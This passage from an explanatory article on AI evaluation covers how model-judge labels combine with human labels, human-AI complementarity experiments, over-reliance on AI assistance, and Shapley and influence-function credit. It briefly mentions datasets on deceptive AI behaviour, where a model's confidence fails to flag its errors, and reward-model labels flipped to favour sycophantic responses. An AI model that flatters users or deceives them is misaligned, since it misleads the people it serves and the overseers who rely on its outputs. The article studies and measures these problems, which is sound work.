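| 0 | 0.094 | 0.0174 | 0.125 | 0.0232 |
| 500 | 0.084 | 0.0166 | 0.118 | 0.0243 |
| 5,000 | 0.080 | 0.0170 | 0.115 | 0.0230 |

Adding 5,000 judge labels narrowed the interval for how often the system followed the policy about as much as 75 extra human labels would have, and the interval for how often it answered correctly about as much as 35 would have. These equivalents are based on interval widths shrinking with the square root of the number of labels. The average errors hardly changed.

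GPT-4o-mini was a lenient judge. It passed 88 per cent of correct answers but also 43 per cent of incorrect ones, so it passed 57 per cent overall when only about 30 per cent were correct. From these figures, the formula for prediction-powered inference gives an interval of about 0.114 for correct answers, close to the 0.115 in the table, so the disappointing result is about what theory would predict for such a judge.

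The judge may have been more accurate than the results suggest, because an answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, including capitalization. Some of the judge's "false" passes were probably correct answers in different words. The test also covered only one system, based on the 8-billion-parameter model Apertus, and one set of questions.

Von Däniken and colleagues also found that what people label can matter as much as how many labels they provide. When they estimated how often a system followed the policy, checking only whether the search had succeeded supplied 58 to 66 per cent of the information from a full label, while checking only whether the answer was correct supplied 29 to 41 per cent. The search result often determines whether the system should have answered.

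### Panels of judges

A developer might try to get around these limits by averaging several judges. This works well only if the judges make different mistakes. If one judge's error has variance $v$ and the errors of two judges have covariance $c$, the error of an average of $m$ judges has variance

$$c+\frac{v-c}{m}$$

As $m$ grows, the second term disappears but $c$ remains, because averaging cancels the mistakes particular to each judge but not the ones they share.

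The number of human labels that a group of judges saves can depend heavily on whether their errors are correlated. Suppose that a judge's errors vary as much as the human scores do and are unrelated to them. Its scores then have a squared correlation of 0.5 with the human scores, and using it can reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of at most 2. Averaging 32 such judges could raise this factor to as much as 33 if their errors were independent. If the errors of any two judges had a correlation of 0.5, the factor would be at most 2.9 with 32 judges and could not exceed 3 with any number.

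In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) measured this overlap in a panel of 32 models from ten companies, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. They used 3,000 items from ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people labelled each item. In two of its three tasks, people decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, they chose the more plausible of two explanations.

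The researchers wanted the panel to reproduce the distribution of people's labels on each item. If people split 60, 30 and 10 per cent between three labels, the panel should too. The researchers measured the squared difference between the panel's shares and the human shares, then calculated how many randomly chosen human labels would give the same average error. On a 60–30–10 item, the expected squared error is 0.54 for one human label and 0.18 for three.

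Across the three tasks, the panel of 32 judges recovered the distribution of human labels about as well as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 independent human labels per item. Adding an unlimited number of similar judges would raise these figures only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

A panel can get a low figure even if it is good at finding the most common human answer. If all 32 judges chose the 60 per cent label on the example item, the squared error would be 0.26, about the same as for two human labels. The panel would have found the majority answer but missed the disagreement among people. This matters to a developer who wants to know how many people would object to an output, but much less to one who needs a single label.

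The result also changes with the quantity that the researchers try to match:

| Quantity matched | Equivalent size of the 32-judge panel |
| --- | --- |
| Errors against the most common human label | 2.0 to 2.2 independent votes |
| Distribution of human labels | 2.3 to 3.8 human labels |
| Variety of the judges' deviations from the human distribution | 4.2 to 6.5 human labels |

The last row is the least useful for deciding how many people to hire, because judges can be wrong in many different ways and still have a poor average. Li and colleagues show that a panel can become more varied while its error increases.

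They repeated the analysis on 1,000 online comments that people had rated as toxic or not, using a different panel of 32 judges. That panel recovered the distribution of human ratings only as well as 1.5 human labels per comment would. Neither test involved comparing chatbot answers or grading long responses, so these numbers don't establish how many human labels model judges can replace in general. The judges also gave a single label each, without a probability or an explanation, which may have hidden some of their uncertainty.

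A small, well-chosen panel of judges can be worth more human labels than a larger one. For panels of five and seven, Li and colleagues started with the most accurate individual judges and replaced up to two of them with judges whose errors overlapped less. The replacements were less accurate individually, but the panels became slightly more accurate, and the number of human labels they were worth rose by 11 to 33 per cent. On one ChaosNLI task, the best five-judge panel chosen this way was worth about 2.5 human labels, more than all 32 judges together. The researchers chose and tested the panels on the same items, so the gain on new items would probably be smaller.

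## Removing the person from AI-assisted evaluation

In the designs described so far, people and model judges mostly gave their verdicts separately. In practice, a person often reviews an output with a model's help, for example by reading its list of possible errors before deciding. A developer who pays for such reviews may want to know what would be lost by using the model alone.

### Why the experiment needs three arms

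The usual experiment compares reviewers who have the model's help with reviewers who don't. That measures what the model adds to the person. Measuring what the person adds to the model requires a third arm, in which the model works alone. In these invented cases, help always raises the person's accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent:

| Person alone | Model alone | Both together | Loss from removing the person | Complementarity |
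| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 60% | 80% | 20 points | 10 points |
| 70% | 75% | 80% | 5 points | 5 points |
| 70% | 85% | 80% | −5 points | −5 points |

The three cases look identical without the model-alone arm. If the model is 85 per cent accurate by itself, removing the person would raise accuracy by 5 points.

*Complementarity* is the amount by which the person and the model together outperform the better of the two alone. If the model is the better one, removing the person reduces performance by this amount. If the person is better, the reduction is larger because it also includes the person's advantage over the model.

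In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI compared code reviews written by people alone, by a model alone, and by people with the model's help. The model, CriticGPT, was a version of GPT-4 trained to point out errors in code written by ChatGPT. The human reviewers were contractors with a median of five years' Python experience. Those who had the model's help started from CriticGPT's review and could edit it. Contractors then rated the reviews without knowing who or what had written them.

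On code with bugs that earlier raters had noticed, contractors assisted by CriticGPT wrote much more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. The benefit of keeping the person was fewer false alarms. Assisted contractors invented fewer bugs and made fewer trivial complaints than CriticGPT, though more than contractors working alone. They often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own, which fits this result. Making CriticGPT write shorter reviews also reduces false alarms, but shorter reviews miss more real problems, and assisted contractors balanced the two better than CriticGPT did at any length tested.

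Most experiments on people working with generative AI don't test the AI alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combines 1,955 results from 420 papers, and only 171 of the results include the AI's performance alone. Across all 1,955 results, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that include the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever was better, people alone or the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations.

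The same researchers had found a similar pattern with mostly older kinds of AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) put the shortfall at 0.23 standard deviations. Combining people and AI improved performance when people were better than the AI alone and worsened it when the AI was better.

These averages cover many kinds of work besides evaluation, and the results vary widely between experiments. AI agents also did the searching and data extraction for the 2026 analysis, with only small human checks. Choosing the better of two measured scores makes the comparison slightly too strict, because the higher score is more likely to have benefited from luck. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that a person helped by a model does better than the model alone.

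### Dividing the work by confidence

A person can add value despite being less accurate than the model overall, if they judge only the items where the model is weak. Suppose a model is 92 per cent accurate on the 80 per cent of items where it is confident, and 57 per cent accurate on the rest. Its overall accuracy is

$$0.8 \times 0.92 + 0.2 \times 0.57 = 0.85$$

A person who is 70 per cent accurate on the remaining items takes them over, and the total rises to

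$$0.8 \times 0.92 + 0.2 \times 0.70 = 0.876$$

The 2.6-point gain is the complementarity between the person and the model. If the person were 75 per cent accurate on the items where the model is confident, their overall accuracy would be only 74 per cent, 11 points below the model's. They can still improve the combined result because they only need to be more than 57 per cent accurate on the items they receive.

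As with targeted training labels, this works only if the developer can find the items where the model is weak. If the person took over a random fifth of the items, total accuracy would fall to 82.8 per cent. Even when the model's confidence is informative, the person never sees its confident mistakes. These make up 6.4 of the model's 15 errors per 100 items, and they may include the ones a developer most wants to catch.

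In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this division at Google DeepMind by checking the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences from Gemini models' responses. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotes and gave a verdict. It repeated this up to 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of attempts that agreed with the most common verdict.

The AI was right on 87.7 per cent of sentences, compared with 75.1 per cent for individual raters and 80.6 per cent for the raters' majority verdict. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the majority was right 71.3 per cent of the time and the AI 60.5 per cent. Giving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent.

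That is about 30 more correct verdicts from roughly 1,500 human ratings, at an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence. The 89.3 per cent may be slightly too high because Jain and colleagues chose the confidence threshold on the same sentences, but a range of other thresholds also gave higher accuracy than the AI alone.

The method worked less well in a broader test with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used questions on expert knowledge, facts, long documents and deception. On 952 test items, the model was right 68.9 per cent of the time and the human raters' majority answer was right 49.9 per cent of the time. The best way of dividing the items between the model and the raters reached 69.3 per cent, about four more correct answers than the model alone. The experiment was far too small to distinguish that gain from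 zero.

One reason is that people did no better than the model where the model's confidence was low. On the 122 test items chosen for low confidence, unaided people scored 28.4 per cent and the model scored 37.7 per cent. On the deception tasks, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. The raters were also not specialists, and specialists might have done much better on the expert questions.

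### How much a person could add

Even the best division of work can't help if the person and the model make the same mistakes. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measure the room for improvement with two quantities:

$$\Omega = P(\text{person right, model wrong}), \qquad R = P(\text{person wrong, model right})$$

They call $\Omega$ the opportunity and $R$ the risk. If someone could always tell whether the model or the human was right, accuracy would be the model's accuracy plus $\Omega$, and the gain over the better of the two would be the smaller of $\Omega$ and $R$. A real method's gain over the model alone is only the human corrections it accepts, minus the correct model answers it replaces with wrong human ones.

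Shi and colleagues collected human judgements on 3,957 items from eight datasets, including questions about deceptive AI behaviour and unsafe plans for household robots. They compared the most common answer of three raters with answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The raters' most common answer was right on 62.5 per cent of the items, and Sonnet's answer was right on 65.3 per cent. Only the raters were right on 12.7 per cent (the opportunity), and only Sonnet was right on 15.5 per cent (the risk), so choosing perfectly between the two would have given 78.0 per cent accuracy.

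Pairing Sonnet with Gemini would have helped less than pairing either model with people. On the test items, choosing perfectly between the two models' answers would have given 74.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 78.1 to 79.1 per cent for choosing between people's answers and either model's. Unaided people were less accurate than Gemini overall but corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to which addition helps most.

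These figures probably overstate the opportunity in everyday evaluation, because the researchers excluded datasets on which models already did very well. They also accepted datasets whose reference answers were as little as 90 per cent accurate, so some of the apparent human corrections could be errors in the reference answers.

Practical methods achieved little of the possible gain. The best simple rule for choosing between Sonnet and unaided people gained 0.9 points on the test items, while a perfect chooser would have gained about 12. Shi and colleagues also tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pairing. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination in hindsight, the average result was 0.3 points below using the better source alone.

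Sonnet's stated confidence was informative, but not enough. When one right and one wrong answer were compared, confidence was higher for the right one about 73 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. On unsafe household tasks, Sonnet sometimes gave the same wrong answer in all five attempts. The rule then kept that answer, which blocked 39 human corrections.

### Which help causes over-reliance

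Besides dividing the items, a developer can show people the model's work. The danger is *over-reliance*, in which people follow the model and make mistakes they would have avoided alone. Jain and colleagues used separate groups of raters to compare nine forms of help with no help. The table shows the effects of eight of these forms on the 280 low-confidence sentences.

| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
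| --- | --- | --- |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotes | More accurate | No clear change |
| Quotes and reasoning, without a verdict | More accurate | No significant fall |
| Verdict alone | More accurate | No significant fall |
| Verdict and confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Quotes, reasoning and verdict | More accurate | Less accurate |
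| Quotes, reasoning, verdict and confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Two full arguments for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

Search results with selected quotes were the only form of help that significantly improved raters' accuracy on these sentences overall. When the AI was right, the quotes raised accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent. When it was wrong, raters scored 64.0 per cent with the quotes and 61.5 per cent without. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86 per cent when the AI was right, but raters made more mistakes when it was wrong, which offset much of the benefit.

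In a larger follow-up, the majority verdict of raters who saw the quotes was right on 84.5 per cent of the low-confidence sentences. Using those verdicts instead of the unaided ratings raised overall accuracy from 89.3 to 91.3 per cent, 3.6 points above the AI alone. Some of the 2-point improvement may have come from practice instead of the quotes, because the unaided ratings came from an earlier round and raters could take part in more than one round.

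Practice clearly mattered in the last round. Individual raters working alone scored 82.7 per cent on the full set, up from 75.1, and dividing the work between the AI and unaided raters reached 90.3 per cent. The quotes no longer helped significantly, and showing raters the AI's full output, with its verdicts and confidence, made them significantly worse. The value of AI assistance, and of the human rater, can therefore change within one project.

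Hiding the model's preferred answer may not prevent over-reliance. Shi and colleagues showed raters three candidate answers from Sonnet with short reasons, in random order and without confidence scores. The raters' overall accuracy barely changed, falling from 62.5 to 61.7 per cent, but on the items Sonnet got wrong when working alone, it fell from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent. The share of all items on which raters could correct Sonnet therefore fell by nearly half, from 12.7 to about 7 per cent, a loss hidden by the small change in overall accuracy.

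Raters often missed a correct alternative that was on the screen. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another candidate was right, only 11 per cent of the raters' choices among the candidates were correct on a dataset of AI deception, and 16 per cent on a dataset of preferences between replies. The reasons for the top answer may have been more convincing.

In a different form of assistance, Gemini split each task into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about. People's accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent. On one dataset of cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96 per cent of the answers, so the raters were mostly reviewing its work.

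Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when groups of people should be treated differently. But Sonnet's suggestions lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on factual questions, perhaps because Sonnet had no web search when it produced them. People given either kind of help also caught fewer of the detailed unsafe plans for household robots.

Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't establish cause and effect, because they collected the data for each condition separately and can't show that they assigned raters at random. Each kind of help also came from a different model.

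The number of raters per item also has to match across groups. In some early data, the unaided group averaged 7.26 responses per question and the aided groups about 3.15. A majority vote among seven people is usually more accurate than one among three, so the help wrongly appeared to reduce accuracy. Shi and colleagues removed the extra responses before their main analysis.

### Tasks that people cannot judge reliably

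All of these comparisons need a standard for deciding which verdicts are right. If people can't judge a task reliably, their verdicts can't serve as that standard. Suppose people are right 60 per cent of the time on a yes-or-no task, the model is right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 42 of every 100 items, and the model is right on 36 of those.

A developer who treated the person's verdict as correct would estimate the model's accuracy at 58 per cent instead of 90. The person would score 100 per cent by definition, and any help that led them to correct their own mistakes would appear to make them less accurate. The three-arm experiment would then favour keeping the person whatever the truth was. Estimating the model's accuracy from its agreement with people doesn't solve this if people and the model make the same mistakes.

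The outcome therefore needs a check that doesn't depend on the reviewers. McAleese and colleagues created one by paying contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each bug. The contractors also checked that a model critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers didn't strictly enforce this. The researchers could then score a review on whether it mentioned the known bug. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, even though the reviewers spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example.

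Without the list of inserted bugs, someone who had missed a bug might have dismissed a correct warning about it as a false alarm. The method's weakness is that the inserted bugs were harder for people to find and usually more serious than the mistakes models naturally make, so the gap between people and models may be different on ordinary code.

Another result from the same project shows why an independent check matters. The researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training examples that a human rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, people reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24 per cent of these cases, they found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second rater gave similarly low ratings to only 6 per cent of "flawless" answers.

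The first raters probably missed many real problems, but the two percentages aren't directly comparable. CriticGPT had selected the answers in the first group, and its critiques could have persuaded reviewers to accept problems that weren't real. Running the code or looking up a disputed fact would help show whether the problems were real.

AI assistance can sometimes break a task that people can't judge into smaller ones that they can. In the GPT-5-mini experiment, Xu and colleagues had the model break down low-confidence items, and people answered questions about the parts where its confidence was low. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 points on factual searches, although there were only about 15 test items per dataset on average. Accuracy didn't improve on any of the three deception datasets. The model broke down the topic of a conversation, such as gardening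 advice, and none of its questions covered whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

Some tasks, such as judging a forecast or a plan, have no verified answer at the time of review. For these, the developer can record the verdicts of the person, the model and the two together, then score them once the result is known. Nobody learns whether a rejected plan would have worked unless it is carried out, so if the stakes are low, the developer can carry out a random share of the rejected plans. Otherwise the developer can count the bad plans each arm approved, but not the good ones it rejected.

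## Dividing credit between human and model judgement

A developer who trains on both human and model labels may want to know how much of the improvement came from each, perhaps to defend the raters' budget or to set a fair price for a dataset. The obvious method is to remove one source at a time and see how far performance falls. That fall is the source's *leave-one-out value*:

$$\text{LOO}_H = V(A \text{ and } H) - V(A), \qquad \text{LOO}_A = V(A \text{ and } H) - V(H)$$

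For human labels, this is the gain from adding them to model labels, one of the four quantities defined at the start. It is the right figure for deciding whether to keep the raters, but not for dividing credit when human and model labels are substitutes.

Suppose that human labels or model labels alone raise a policy's win rate from 50 to 70 per cent, and that using both also gives 70. Removing either source while keeping the other changes nothing, so each gets a value of zero, although together they produced the whole 20-point gain. A developer who removed both sources because of these results would lose that gain.

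By contrast, the method gives too much total credit when each source helps only in combination with the other. If neither source helps alone and both together gain 20 points, removing either one loses all 20, so the two leave-one-out values add up to 40 points of credit for a 20-point gain.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value avoids both problems by averaging a source's contribution over every order in which the sources could have joined. Two sources can join in only two orders, so

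$$\phi_H = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[V(H)-V(\varnothing)\right]+\tfrac{1}{2}\left[V(A \text{ and } H)-V(A)\right]$$

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[V(A)-V(\varnothing)\right]+\tfrac{1}{2}\left[V(A \text{ and } H)-V(H)\right]$$

where $V(\varnothing)$ is the outcome with no labels.

For example, in the summarisation results from Lee and colleagues, the win rate against the starting model was 73 per cent with human labels and 71 per cent with model labels. The baseline with no labels is 50 per cent. This example assumes that training on both sets would also have given 73 per cent.

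| Method | Human labels | Model labels | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each source alone | 23 | 21 | 44 |
| Leave-one-out | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Shapley value | 12.5 | 10.5 | 23 |

Only the Shapley values add up to the 23 points that human and model labels gain together. Human labels gain 23 points alone and model labels gain 21, for a total of 44, so 21 points overlap. The Shapley value splits this overlap equally, which leaves 12.5 points for human labels and 10.5 for model labels.

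The equal split is a convention about fairness. The economist Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that his formula is the only one that meets four conditions, which *It Pays to Brag?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) restates. The credits must add up to the whole gain. A source that never changes the outcome must get no credit. Sources that always contribute equally must get equal credit. If the outcome is the sum of two others, such as a helpfulness score plus a harmlessness score, each source's credit must be the sum of its credits for those two. Doron-Arad and Mossel consider this last condition harder to defend than the first two.

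With only two sources, the Shapley value contains less new information than it seems to. Subtracting one formula from the other gives

$$\phi_H-\phi_A = V(H)-V(A)$$

which is the swap difference. The human credit is therefore half of the total gain plus half of the swap difference, and it is as uncertain as they are. The narrower interval estimated earlier for Lee and colleagues' swap difference ran from about −1 to +5 points. If the total gain is exactly 23, the human credit is between 11 and 14 points, so these results can't establish which source deserves more.

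The 12.5 points are also not what the developer would lose by dismissing the raters. Under the same assumption, that loss is 2 points.

Credit for the overlap could also be divided in other ways. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (2026) considers how to pay publishers when several of them could have supplied the same information for an AI-generated answer. The payment could be split equally, go entirely to whoever published first, or depend on what each publisher adds to what the others could provide. Each rule is the Shapley value of a differently defined game. In Lee and colleagues' case, the human labels existed first, so a rule that credits whichever came first would give the human labels all 23 points.

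### What happened when Lee and colleagues combined the labels

The 73 per cent for both sources together is an assumption. Lee and colleagues trained a summarisation policy on both human and model labels, and it won 71 per cent of comparisons with the starting model. In the same evaluation, the policy trained on human labels alone won 74 per cent. When raters compared the two policies directly, the combined one won 48 per cent of the time. Neither difference between the two policies was statistically significant.

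This table repeats the calculation with the measured figures. That experiment had no policy trained on model labels alone, so the figure for such a policy in every row comes from the main comparison.

| Figures used | Human alone | Model alone | Both | Leave-one-out, human / model | Shapley, human / model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main comparison, with 73% assumed for both | 73% | 71% | 73% | 2 / 0 | 12.5 / 10.5 |
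| Combined experiment | 74% | 71% | 71% | 0 / −3 | 12 / 9 |
| Combined experiment, adjusted for length | 67% | 59% | 61% | 2 / −6 | 9.5 / 1.5 |

The unadjusted Shapley values barely change, because half of each one comes from the large gain over having no labels. The leave-one-out values are all small enough to be noise. The bottom row is weaker evidence for human labels than it looks, because it depends on a length adjustment that gave 67 per cent for human labels here and 61 per cent in the main comparison. With 61 per cent, the credits would be 6.5 and 4.5.

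The combined policy also wasn't simply trained on the two earlier sets of labels. Lee and colleagues describe generating new summaries with both the starting model and the policy trained on human labels, then having PaLM 2 Large supply preferences. If PaLM 2 Large compared those summaries, the human labels had already influenced what it was judging, so the 71 per cent is only a rough estimate of $V(A \text{ and } H)$.

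Lee and colleagues suggest two designs that might show a benefit from combining human and model labels. One uses many more model labels than human ones, since model labels are cheaper. The other trains on model labels first, then has people compare the resulting policy's responses. Those responses would exist only because of the earlier training, so the value of the human labels would depend on the actual order of training. The Shapley value, however, averages over imagined orders and assumes that each combination of sources has the same outcome in any order.

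### More than two sources

An exact Shapley calculation for human and model labels needs only three trained policies, one for each source and one for both. Crediting separate groups of raters or several judges takes many more, because $n$ sources require $2^n-1$ policies.

Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, train only one policy per source. They start each policy from the same model and record how much the training changes the log-probability of each response. They then add up these changes to estimate the effect of any combination of sources. In theory, this gives the exact ranking of responses that a model would produce after training on those sources one after another, in any order. In tests on groups of three, six and nine sources, the errors were no more than twice the ordinary variation between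 repeated training runs.

Tamine and colleagues then valued nine sources of preference data without the 511 training runs this would otherwise have taken. The values were broadly similar under three reward models, though under one of them the values for ShareGPT and UltraChat differed noticeably from those for the other sources. They stress that a source's value depends on the chosen measure of quality.

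The nine sources came from UltraFeedback and differed in where their prompts originated. The dataset's preferences come from a language model's scores, so the results don't divide credit between people and models. No published study appears to apply the Shapley value to a mixture of human and model preference labels.

This shortcut could also be misleading for such a mixture. If the two sources gave identical labels on the same pairs, training on the pooled labels would target the same policy as training on either set alone. The shortcut instead estimates the result of training on one set after the other, which would push the policy twice as far in the same direction. A developer who pools labels would do better to train the three policies.

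### How credit can distort the choice of method

Suppose a company uses Shapley credit to set the pay of the team that runs its model judge. With the illustrative figures, training on model labels alone gains 21 points, all credited to the team. Adding human labels raises the gain to 23 points but cuts the team's credit to 10.5. The team therefore earns more if the human raters are left out, even though the policy would be worse.

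Doron-Arad and Mossel prove that this problem is general. They consider rules that distribute the whole gain, give nothing to anyone who could not have contributed, and give no extra credit for overlapping contributions. Under any such rule, the person who chooses the method can earn the most by choosing the worst one. These rules also can't give credit for methods that nobody used, so if the company trains only on model labels, human raters get no credit, even if their labels would have produced an equally good policy. The credit therefore doesn't measure how useful their labels would have been, though it may be a reasonable way to pay people.

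One of their alternatives divides the gain equally among everyone who could have contributed under some available method. The judge's team would then get 10.5 points for leaving the raters out and 11.5 for including them, so it would choose the better policy. But the company would have to credit raters for labels it never collected, and few companies would agree to that.

### The influence of a single label

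Credit for a whole set of labels doesn't reveal which ones helped. Training a new reward model without each label in turn would take far too long, so researchers use *influence functions* to estimate what would happen if one label counted slightly more. For a training label $d$, the influence on a reward model's validation loss is

$$I(d) = -\nabla L_{\text{val}}(\theta)^{\top}\, C^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(d;\theta)$$

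$\theta$ stands for the reward model's parameters, and $\ell(d;\theta)$ is its loss on the label, which is high when the model's scores contradict the label. The matrix $C$ describes how sharply the total training loss curves around the current parameters. The vector $-C^{-1}\nabla\ell$ gives the direction and speed at which the parameters would move if the label had more weight. Multiplying by $\nabla L_{\text{val}}$ converts this movement into a change in the loss on a separate set of validation labels. A training label with positive influence makes the reward model worse on the validation set.

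A simple case is a reward model with one parameter, a bonus for each extra word. A training label that marks the longer response as better pushes the bonus up. If most validation labels mark the shorter response as better, a higher bonus raises the validation loss, so the training label has a positive influence and looks harmful.

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, used this method to look for biased labels. They reversed 6.56 per cent of 15,000 human comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data so that the longer response won. In a separate experiment, they reversed 4.17 per cent of the labels to favour sycophantic responses, which flatter the user or agree too readily. They trained a reward model based on Llama 3 8B on each altered dataset and ranked the labels by influence.

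For length, the validation set contained 2,629 comparisons in which people had preferred the shorter response. A randomly chosen reversed label had a higher influence than a randomly chosen unaltered one 80 per cent of the time. For sycophancy, with 171 validation comparisons, this happened 71 per cent of the time. Other scoring methods reached about 60 per cent or less, and guessing would give 50 per cent.

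That is useful for deciding which labels to recheck, but not accurate enough for deleting labels automatically. If the method were set to catch 80 per cent of the labels reversed for length, it would also flag about a third of the unaltered ones. Only about one in seven of the flagged labels would be ones the researchers had reversed.

Some of the other flagged labels were probably wrong too. Min and colleagues ran the length test on the original data and had four people, two of them authors, compare the responses again without seeing the original labels. The new verdict contradicted the original label in 47 of the 100 cases that looked most harmful, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random. In the sycophancy test, the counts were 55 and 33.

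Influence functions are less suited to dividing credit between whole sources. If the reward model has fully minimised its training loss, the influences of all its training labels add up to zero, because increasing every label's weight by the same proportion doesn't change the model. If the dataset mixes human and model labels, the totals for the two sources would then be equal and opposite, so one source would look helpful and the other harmful even if both had improved the reward model.

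The estimates are also approximate, because the formula assumes a simpler loss surface than a language model has, and Min and colleagues approximate $C^{-1}$ and compress the gradients to make the calculation feasible. They measured effects on reward models without training any policies.

### Whose labels are in the validation set?

An influence score depends on which judgements the validation set treats as correct. Min and colleagues repeated the length test with a validation set in which people had preferred the longer response. A reversed label now had a higher influence than an unaltered one only 20 per cent of the time, so the labels the researchers had deliberately reversed looked more useful than the rest.

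Reversing suspicious labels also raised accuracy on one kind of comparison and lowered it on the other. In the sycophancy experiment, Min and colleagues reversed the 6.26 per cent of labels with the highest influence and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy rose from 56 to 72 per cent on comparisons where the less sycophantic response had won, and fell from 74 to 68 per cent on those where the more sycophantic response had won. The fall was only 9 comparisons out of 150, so it could be due to chance.

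The length experiment showed a similar pattern, but its results are hard to trust. Even the reward model trained on the original labels was right on only about 49 per cent of the two validation sets combined, which is no better than guessing.

The same issue arises when a developer compares human and model labels. Suppose a judge favours long answers and people don't. The judge's votes for long answers will look harmful if people labelled the validation set, but if the judge labelled it, the human votes for short answers will look harmful, including those that correct the judge's bias. Fifty validation labels were enough for good results in Min and colleagues' tests, so it is practical to have people supply them. The validation pairs should be similar to the data being assessed, because using pairs from another dataset lowered the success rate for length from 80 to 62 per cent.

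Min and colleagues also simulated an expert who labels 432 comparisons and a non-expert who labels 8,218. Each simulated labeller is a formula that gives different weights to correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The researchers adjusted the non-expert's weights using the expert's labels as the validation set, and agreement between the two rose by about 16 points from 73 per cent. This works well if the expert knows better, but if the two just have different tastes, it replaces one person's preferences with another's.

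### Human judgement inside the model judge

The experiments so far have treated model labels as a separate source from human ones. But people's judgements also shaped the judge. Lee and colleagues' summarisation judge, PaLM 2 Large, relied on at least four kinds of human input:

| Human input | How it reached the judge | Comparison that could measure its value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text written by people | Google trained PaLM 2 on it | None that is practical |
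| Instructions with example answers | Google fine-tuned PaLM 2 to follow instructions | The same model before this fine-tuning |
| Criteria for a good summary | The researchers put them in the prompt | The same prompt without the criteria |
| Human labels on 3,000 to 4,000 pairs | The researchers used them to choose the prompt | A prompt chosen without the labels |

Google had not trained these versions of PaLM 2 with reinforcement learning. Developers often train chat models on preference labels, so a current judge may have been trained on more human feedback than this one was.

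Lee and colleagues' results can be used to estimate the value of the criteria. The detailed prompt defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, much like the instructions given to human raters. The researchers tested this prompt and a short one without criteria, each with and without asking the judge to reason first. The table shows the judge's agreement with human labels.

| | Without criteria | With criteria |
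| --- | --- | --- |
| Without reasoning | 76.1% | 77.4% |
| With reasoning | 77.5% | 78.0% |

These are the four outcomes needed for a two-source Shapley calculation, which gives the criteria 0.9 points of credit and the reasoning 1.0, for a total of 1.9. The criteria and reasoning are partial substitutes, since the criteria add 1.3 points without the reasoning but only 0.5 with it.

The same calculation attributes about −0.8 points to the criteria on helpful dialogue and 0.1 on harmless dialogue. All of these effects are small compared with the sampling error, and they are effects on agreement, which predicted policy quality poorly in this study. The criteria may also have added little because PaLM 2 had already learned from human text what makes a good summary.

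Choosing the prompt with human labels seems to have mattered somewhat more. The eleven prompts tested on summaries averaged 76.1 per cent agreement, so picking the best one gained 1.9 points over picking at random. On each kind of dialogue, the gain was about 1.5 points. Without human labels, a developer hoping to improve the judge could also easily have adopted either of two techniques that lowered agreement. Adding eight worked examples to the detailed summarisation prompt lowered it to 69.8 per cent, and averaging verdicts over 16 different explanations lowered it from 78.0 to between 72.8 and 76.2 per cent.

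The usual comparison of costs omits these human labels. For summaries, Lee and colleagues sampled 15 per cent of the training pairs, or roughly 14,000, and kept the 3,000 to 4,000 on which raters were very confident. A developer who did the same without an existing dataset would need to pay for all 14,000 labels, about $9,400 at the 2023 price of $0.67 each, compared with about $5,500 for model labels on all 92,000 pairs. A smaller sample would probably have been enough to choose a prompt, but the "model-only" policy still depended on human labels for the same task.

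### New labels and past judgement

Lee and colleagues' 2-point difference estimates how much human labels added on this task, given that PaLM 2, its prompt and the starting policy already existed. It doesn't measure how much the method depends on people, since new human labels can add almost nothing even when the judge would not exist without human writing.

One objection is that imagining a model judge without human text doesn't help divide the credit. There would be no language model to act as a judge, so human text would get full credit, but by the same reasoning so would the electricity supply. Nor is any developer choosing between a judge trained on human text and one trained without it.

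The objection is right about the total, as adding human text to the Shapley calculation shows. Assume that labels from either source are useless without the text, and that the text alone gains nothing over the starting model. Averaging over the six possible orders gives these credits:

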